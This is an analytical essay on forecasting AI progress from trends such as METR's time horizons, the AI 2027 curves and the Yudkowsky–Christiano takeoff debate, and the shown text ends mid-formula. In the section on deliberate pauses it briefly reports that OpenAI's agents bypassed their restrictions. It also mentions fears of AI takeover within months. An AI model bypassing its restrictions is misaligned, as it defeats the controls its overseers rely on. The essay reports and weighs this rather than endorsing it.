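The usual argument for forecasting AI capabilities from compute relies on "scaling laws". In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured their *loss*, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew. In their formula, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11 per cent.

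In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a different formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the amount of text it learns from. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both the model and its supply of text about 3.2 times larger. As scale increases, loss under the first formula keeps falling towards zero, while loss under the second never falls below 1.69, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve would have to flatten somewhere, though their data did not show where.

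Both formulas describe prediction error, but they don't specify how far it must fall before a model can find a fault in a program or run an experiment. Forecasting those abilities requires a series that measures performance at tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of a model's ability based on how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks the model can complete.

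METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. Where it has no such times, it relies on estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The model usually passes most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR fits a curve to these results, for which METR (2026) gives the formula

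probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

in a slightly different notation. Here *t* is the length of the task for a person, *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1. It should pass two thirds of 30-minute tasks and one third of two-hour tasks. One can also read off the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which in this case is 15 minutes.

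Finally, METR plots each record-setting model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line to the points. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas much office work depends on knowing colleagues and past decisions. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer.

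### One starting point and three forecasts

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The best model was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the line began. The forecasts below start from 320 minutes and apply the formula for steady doubling:

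| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,611 hours |

The forecasts for 2027 range from less than two working weeks to forty, counting 40 hours as a week. All three lines use the same recent models and differ only in how many older ones they include.

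Error bars don't cover this difference. For the window that starts in 2023, METR gave a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. Those limits imply horizons of 57 and 26 hours after one year, and both of the other windows give results outside that range. The interval describes how the estimate might vary with a different set of tasks, but it holds the starting date fixed.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The one-year forecast is 44 hours using the slowest doubling time and the top of that interval, and 49 hours using the fastest doubling time and the bottom. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about both the starting point and the doubling time and still give almost the same forecast.

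A longer window has more data and is less easily thrown off by one unusual model, but using one means assuming that whatever drove progress in 2019 still drives it now. A window starting in 2024 avoids that assumption but relies on fewer models. Forecasters still have to choose a window however many data points they add, because the 2019 models are relevant only if the same process produced them and the recent models.

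Forecasters often compromise between the long-run trend and a possible recent acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a forecast she made in January for the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours, but she raised her central guess to 24 hours because she couldn't tell whether progress had really sped up. The adjustment was sensible enough, though its size came from her judgement rather than the trend line.

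Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning much more heavily, which was a plausible reason to suspect a change around 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This works well for programming, where a computer can check the answer. Even so, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, thought progress in 2025 had been only somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

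METR's change of tasks also shortened the doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. This made the trend line steeper, even though most of the models were the same. METR thought the new tasks were better overall, but suspected that their spread of difficulty differed slightly from that of the old ones.

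Other sources of error matter less to the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that no person had finished. Individual horizons changed a good deal, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. We would expect this from an error that affects all tasks alike. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, and the line shifts upwards without becoming steeper. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test.

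### Readings near the ceiling

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from 320 minutes with the three doubling times gives a horizon of about 7, 8 or 9 hours by then. METR's estimate was higher, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but all three predictions fall within the interval Cotra quotes, 5.3 to 66 hours.

The two estimates are also not quite comparable. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, while the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. If the full 20 per cent applies to Opus 4.5, its horizon was 256 minutes, and the forecasts for November 2026 fall from 19, 37 and 93 hours to about 15, 30 and 74, a much smaller difference than the choice of window makes.

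METR's note on the correction shows how weakly supported the estimate is for a model as strong as Opus 4.6. The task set had no task longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. In one test, METR altered the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours because the curve became steeper and reached 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

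In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Before the correction, all three forecasts for November were above that limit. Whether METR measured 20 hours or 90, the result would have shown little more than that the model was too capable for the test, so nobody could have used the old tasks to determine which window was right.

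METR replaced its task set with a harder one on 20 November 2026, almost a year after the release of Opus 4.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the change in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR found some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the results useful.

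Others have tried to estimate time horizons beyond the ceiling from indexes that combine many tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, close to the middle forecast of 37 hours. But Todd assumed that an index and the time horizon would keep moving together as they had among earlier models, so his estimate is also an extrapolation and can't confirm the forecast.

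Naam mainly objects that these lengths have little relation to real work. He writes that, in records from inside AI companies, models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied.

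The second claim depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent as the success threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and put these figures into METR's formula, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

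This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of tasks they describe. Still, it shows how a forecaster can see rapid growth and a critic very little in the same records. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends on its own tasks, so forecasters may not have expected the choice between them to matter.

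### Three curves through seven models

Every forecast so far has assumed a constant doubling time, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The most public dispute about this assumption concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In one of the curves behind its forecasts, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

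Unlike an exponential, such a curve makes the horizon infinite on a definite date. If the next doubling takes *D* days, the one after takes 0.9*D*, then 0.81*D*, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 10*D* days in total. The date doesn't depend on how long the horizon is today. A five-second horizon and a five-hour horizon would become infinite on the same date if their next doublings took equally long.

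AI 2027 argued for this shape on the grounds that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one hour to two may require more. It also argued that an AI able to do everything people do would have no longest task, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" replied that these arguments were too weak to support such a dramatic curve, that the starting point hardly affected the result, and that a graph the AI 2027 team had circulated did not show the curve their model used. The team accepted some of the criticisms and later revised their forecasts.

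METR defends the exponential because it found that this curve fit the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

The data since 2023, though, are compatible with all three shapes. METR's January table gives new estimates for seven models. The first curve below doubles every 130.8 days. The second follows the *AI 2027* rule, with the doubling after November 2025 taking 95 days. The third grows towards a ceiling of 100 hours. All three pass through 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and stay inside METR's interval for each of the other models.

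| Model and release date | METR's estimate and interval | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Levelling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 min (32–106) | 75 | 61 | 78 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 min (74–201) | 99 | 80 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 101 min (58–170) | 119 | 99 | 123 |
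| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 min (117–480) | 180 | 157 | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 min (170–729) | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| *Forecast, November 2026* | | 37 hours | 130 hours | 28 hours |
| *Forecast, November 2027* | | 255 hours | 81,000 hours | 73 hours |

The second curve's forecast for 2027 is about forty years of full-time work, and the curve reaches infinity in mid-2028. The third curve's ceiling is arbitrary, since a ceiling of 50 or 1,000 hours would fit nearly as well. METR likewise says that tiny differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. These points are therefore a poor basis for forecasting a particular ceiling, though there may still be one.

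Staying inside the intervals is an easy test to pass, and a statistician might find that one curve fits somewhat better than the others. But she could not expect to settle a difference between 73 hours and 81,000 hours with data from seven models. Adding Opus 4.6 doesn't settle it either, because the curves give between about 7.7 and 9 hours for February 2026, all within its interval and below METR's estimate.

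An exponential trend is a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, so choosing it for its simplicity leaves open Goodman's problem of which patterns are projectible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a practical reason to worry about the scale. It estimates how hard each task is for an AI from the models' results, then compares this with how long the task takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Above that, difficulty rose steadily with length. So it is much easier for a model to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

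METR estimates that the best models had a time horizon of under four minutes in 2023 and an hour by early 2025, so they crossed this easy stretch between those dates. If Fithian is right, part of the rapid growth in that period reflects the way METR measures ability. Projecting that part forward would be a mistake, because no one has found another easy stretch ahead.

### What drives the curve

To choose between the curves, forecasters need to know what produces the growth. A constant doubling time makes sense if developers multiply their inputs by about the same factor each year and get the same return from them. A faster-than-exponential curve needs a feedback loop in which progress speeds up further progress, and the obvious candidate is AI doing AI research. Under the *AI 2027* rule, progress gets about 11 per cent faster with each doubling of the horizon, so its pace doubles after six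 to seven doublings.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power only if every stage is strong enough. The second stage could fail, for instance, if researchers had plenty of ideas but not enough chips to test them.

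In November 2026 METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

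This is the best evidence so far for a steepening curve, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a sudden acceleration. The problem of the window applies here too, because "twice as fast" depends on which earlier years are used for comparison.

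Naam notes that the acceleration partly reflects Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi considers another explanation, a single jump at Mythos with the same rate of growth before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, though he allows that the public models alone could fit it.

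These explanations lead to different forecasts. If spending caused the acceleration, the pace should drop when spending growth slows. If the acceleration was a single jump, the line should return to its old slope at a higher level. If AI labour is the cause and the loop is strong, each doubling should keep taking less time than the last, even at a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing. One measured increase in pace fits all three explanations, so forecasters would need to track the pace through several more doublings, along with each company's compute and its use of AI in research.

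The case for levelling off depends on finding a limit, and one possible limit is the range of work that reinforcement learning can improve. Training has worked best where a computer can check the answer, and the models METR evaluated did poorly at designing tests. OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own research, where agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A forecaster who thinks AI research depends mainly on the weaker skills could accept METR's exponential for checkable tasks and still expect the feedback loop to stall.

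Davidson thinks the loop has become more likely, but he still considers a shortage of compute for experiments plausible later. He argues that a doubling of the pace has ruled out the strongest versions of that view, but not versions in which the shortage starts to matter only once AI does much more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and said it had no confidence in the conclusion.

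## What counts as a reason to doubt a trend forecast, 2021–2026

A *specific* doubt about a forecast gives evidence against one inference in particular, as when someone shows that a company can't get enough electricity for the computers its forecast assumes. People who distrust a forecast often raise a *general* doubt instead, that nothing guarantees the trend will continue. Hume showed that this is true, but it applies equally to every inductive inference, including every curve anyone has drawn through METR's time horizons.

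Suppose a forecaster assigns a 60 per cent probability to steady exponential growth, 20 per cent to faster growth and 20 per cent to levelling off. She then reads Hume and sets aside 1 per cent for the possibility that the past is no guide at all. Her other probabilities fall to 59.4, 19.8 and 19.8 per cent, and steady growth is still three times as likely as either alternative. People expect progress to level off mainly because earlier technologies levelled off, so Hume's argument applies to that forecast as much as to the others.

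A forecaster can't become less sure of an exponential trend without raising the probability of some alternative, and a general doubt about induction gives her no basis for choosing which one. If she finds that many similar trends broke after a few years, she has a good reason to widen her range, but that reason is ordinary inductive evidence. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to estimate from a trend's past how likely it is to continue. If a trend has lasted seven years, the rule puts the chance of an eighth at 8/9 and the chance of three more at 8/11, or 73 per cent. The rule ignores everything else she knows about the trend, but it gives her and a critic a specific number to argue about.

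Forecasters rarely describe their disagreements in these terms, and applying the philosophers' distinction to them is an inference from the debate about Strawson. Yudkowsky did connect induction with AI in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, a software engineer, had argued that no intelligence is truly general, since each works only in certain environments. Yudkowsky agreed that people would do badly in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past, but thought this had no practical bearing on AI in our world. Hume would have asked how Yudkowsky knew that our world's future is related to its past, but this didn't matter for the argument with Chollet, who relied on past experience too.

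### Why clock speeds stalled and transistor counts did not

In 2003 an engineer could have plotted two trends as straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The clock speed of processors, the number of cycles they run each second, had risen from about 33 million in 1990 to a billion in 2000, doubling roughly every two years. The number of transistors on a chip had also doubled about every two years, and for longer. Many past observations supported each trend, and the general doubt about induction applied equally to both.

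Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles a second (3.8 GHz) in November 2004. If clock speeds had kept growing at the old rate, they would have reached about 120 GHz ten years later, but in 2014 Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at about 4.4 GHz. Transistor counts still averaged almost exactly one doubling every two years, rising from 125 million in the Pentium 4 of early 2004 to 57 billion in Apple's M1 Max of 2021, which has a lower clock speed than the Pentium 4.

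The reason was heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed,

where capacitance measures the charge each transistor must move for a given voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its size. Twice as many fit in the same area, capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 of what they were, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power used by each square millimetre is then multiplied by 2 × 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, which is about 1, so the chip gets no hotter.

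By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.7 × 1.4, or about 2. Heat per square millimetre would then double with each generation and be eight times as great after three. Engineers stopped raising the clock speed so that they could keep adding transistors.

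Some people predicted that clock speeds would stop rising. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that if designers carried on as before, chips would match a nuclear reactor for heat per unit of area by about 2005 and the surface of the sun by about 2015. He had a specific reason to doubt the trend in clock speed, but not the one in transistor counts, and he gave an approximate date. Someone who said only that all exponentials end would also have been right about clock speed, but they could have said so in 1990, fourteen years too early, and could say the same about transistor counts today.

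### Yudkowsky and Christiano on trends and mechanisms

Gelsinger understood the physics behind his trend. Nobody has an equally good theory of AI progress, and in 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued at length about what to do without one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had a similar dispute in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that AI would transform the world gradually, as agriculture and industry had, with each invention making the next one easier.

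Christiano also expected a fairly smooth path, though a much faster one. In a 2018 essay he predicted that the world economy would double in some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 per cent or so today, so even his "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is fairly good at it, and people will already be using it.

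Yudkowsky thought that smooth trends could hide an abrupt change, and compared AI with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to *k* further neutrons, and *k* is less than 1, a single neutron produces a chain of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons in all. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* passes 1, the chain sustains itself and grows. The pile becomes only slightly bigger in between, but its behaviour changes completely.

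The comparison is a good reason not to trust a curve merely because it is smooth, but a weaker reason to give up extrapolation. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first such pile in Chicago in 1942, they plotted a quantity that would fall to zero as the reaction became self-sustaining, extended the line, and predicted to within a layer or two how high the pile had to be. They knew from theory which quantity to extrapolate. Yudkowsky had no such quantity for AI, so he was specific about the mechanism but gave no date.

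Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky took the win as an example of a sudden jump. Christiano thought he was exaggerating it, and asked him to picture a graph of the strength of chess programs over time and say whether neural networks made a visible jump there. Goodman's problem arises here again, because whether AlphaGo broke a trend depends on whether one plots Go programs, game-playing programs in general, or the money people spent on them.

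Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to find a question they disagreed on that would soon be settled: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems.

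Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though one question is little evidence. He gave the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's way of forecasting by at least two to one. But the result is only weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, because a fast but gradual trend could also have produced the medal.

By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. A gradual path could also get very fast near its end, so this does not settle the 2021 argument in Yudkowsky's favour. The world economy has not yet come close to doubling in four years.

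### Limits on inputs

Objections based on power and chips are most like the case of clock speeds. If the electricity for the largest training runs doubles every year, a company that now needs 300 megawatts will need almost 10,000 in five years, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Utilities take years to build that much capacity, and a critic can compare their plans with the forecast. This is evidence against extending the compute trend very far, but weaker evidence against a forecast of capabilities, since developers also learn to get more from the same computers.

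*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that bottlenecks will hold AI back however clever it becomes. It cites the Manhattan Project, which spent 4 per cent of its budget on the scientists' laboratory at Los Alamos and 80 per cent on factories for uranium and plutonium. It also cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

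The chip example supports a narrower conclusion than the article draws from it. Density kept doubling throughout because the industry kept hiring. Rising costs end a trend only when people can't or won't keep paying them, so a forecaster needs to know how fast the inputs can grow as well as how fast the returns diminish. The Manhattan Project is a better warning about tasks that need factories than about writing software.

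The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Part of his case is that reinforcement learning at first used so little computing power that companies could multiply it at little extra cost. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 unit of computing power and the rest of a model's training uses 100. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. If the early, cheap increases produced much of the recent progress, companies can't repeat it without spending far more.

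Ord's doubt is specific and has a date, so people will be able to check it. METR's investigation at Anthropic counts somewhat against it, because progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. But METR studied only one company, before Ord's date, and a company can make good progress for a year through better methods and still face the higher costs later.

### Doubts about the feedback loop

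Ramez Naam's doubts concern acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he predicted that AI would progress faster than nearly any other technology, but estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, this puts the equivalent of *k* in the chain reaction between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement would then lead to others that together added 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain, and the process would die away.

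Part of Naam's evidence was that OpenAI's models reliably complete only short research tasks. Even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. *AI 2027* had forecast 80 per cent success on 11-hour tasks by July 2026, though Naam admits that the scenario and OpenAI's records cover different kinds of task.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the blog that published Naam's essay, lists among his arguments that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. Naam had said that he could be wrong and asked for better data, and some of the data soon went against that argument. In November, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The finding drew on the company's internal index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according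 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength might still be right, since a company can work faster with better tools without each improvement leading to another of the same size.

*AI 2027* used a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite on a specific date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, a quantity could double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on, and still be finite on every date.

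The paper emphasizes how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If developers need at least three months to train each new model, there can be at most four rounds a year, however good the models get, so infinitely many improvements could not happen before a fixed date. This gives forecasters a reason to doubt the *AI 2027* curve that does not apply to the exponential or to some much steeper curves.

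### Doubts about what the trend measures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50 per cent success rate used in METR's graph, because few people would rely on an assistant who failed at half their tasks. This is a specific doubt about what the time horizon means, and it could be right even if the trend continues for years.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives figures that support him. On the tasks METR was using at the end of 2025, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as for older models. Those two numbers imply a slope of about 0.58 in METR's formula, which then gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95 per cent success. That last figure is unreliable because it is sensitive to a few failures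 at very short tasks, but it shows how much the headline number depends on the threshold.

Marcus's objection is weaker against the doubling time. As long as the slope stays the same, the 80 per cent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 per cent one, and both lines rise at the same rate. A manager who wants 95 per cent reliability can accept METR's trend and expect useful AI some years later than the 50 per cent line implies. The objection casts doubt on the doubling time only if the slope changes as models improve, and OpenAI's research records give some evidence that it does.

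### When people decide to stop

In 2026 forecasters also had to consider that companies might slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and paused training of its most capable models again in September, after its agents bypassed their restrictions. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

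A short pause shifts a trend line to the right without making it flatter. If the horizon doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks and then resumes at its old pace will be about 8 per cent below the original line on any later date. The measurements are much too uncertain to detect a gap that small. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

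A long pause across the industry would be a reason to doubt a trend forecast, and the forecast could help cause one. If people believe a forecast of dangerous AI in 2027, they may stop the work that would have made it come true. Many forecasters therefore add a condition. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts what will happen if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The condition makes sense, but it means that after a long pause nobody could say whether the forecast had been right.

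### How the forecasts have fared

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so most of the record consists of revisions. Sarma and colleagues report a large shift in forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, and another in two surveys of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its own forecasts, including those in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

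| Who and what | Earlier median | Later median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, artificial general intelligence | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| AI researchers, machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Kokotajlo, an AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 (around New Year 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
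| Lifland, an AI company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | About 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

The rows can't be compared because their milestones differ, but the forecast in every row moved earlier. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster reacted too slowly. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, since during 2025 it had moved its dates later.

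Extrapolating from past revisions is not a credible way to correct for this. The Metaculus date came closer by about six years for each year that passed, and if that continued, the forecast date would match the current date in 2027. But this calculation draws a straight line through two data points, with no account of why volunteers' opinions should keep moving at that rate. Its agreement with the *AI 2027* date is a coincidence and gives no reason to take that date more seriously.

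A few predictions can now be tentatively checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the panel gave a probability of 81 per cent, and another quarter gave only 30. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had taken 88 hours to solve one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. If the proof holds up, the event came about fourteen years before the deadline, but the optimists had given it only 2.7 times the probability that the pessimists had.

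Several gradings of *AI 2027* have produced very different results. In February 2026 its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about eighteen months. In September Naam found OpenAI's models far behind the scenario on real research tasks. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. All three could be correct, since they compare different things with the scenario.

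The November update also describes a clear failure. The team estimated from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the figure is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. They looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

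They then made new forecasts by several methods. Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The third method discards more than 95 per cent of the model's runs and trusts the rest, which is sensible if the model had the wrong numbers but not if it had the wrong structure. The METR estimate, which influenced the team's overall forecast most, is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, says that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and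 that including other developers' models gave 1.4. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of that smaller increase, it would have multiplied the old rate by about 1.3, which would have surprised the team much less.

### Why a short record decides little

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) explained that they had been looking for alternatives to the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Three months of results are too few to show whether they chose the better method, and more questions would help less than one might think.

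The trouble is that the answers tend to go together. If AI progress is fast this year, an optimist will probably be right about programming, mathematics and revenue all at once, and he will have learnt roughly one thing. Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

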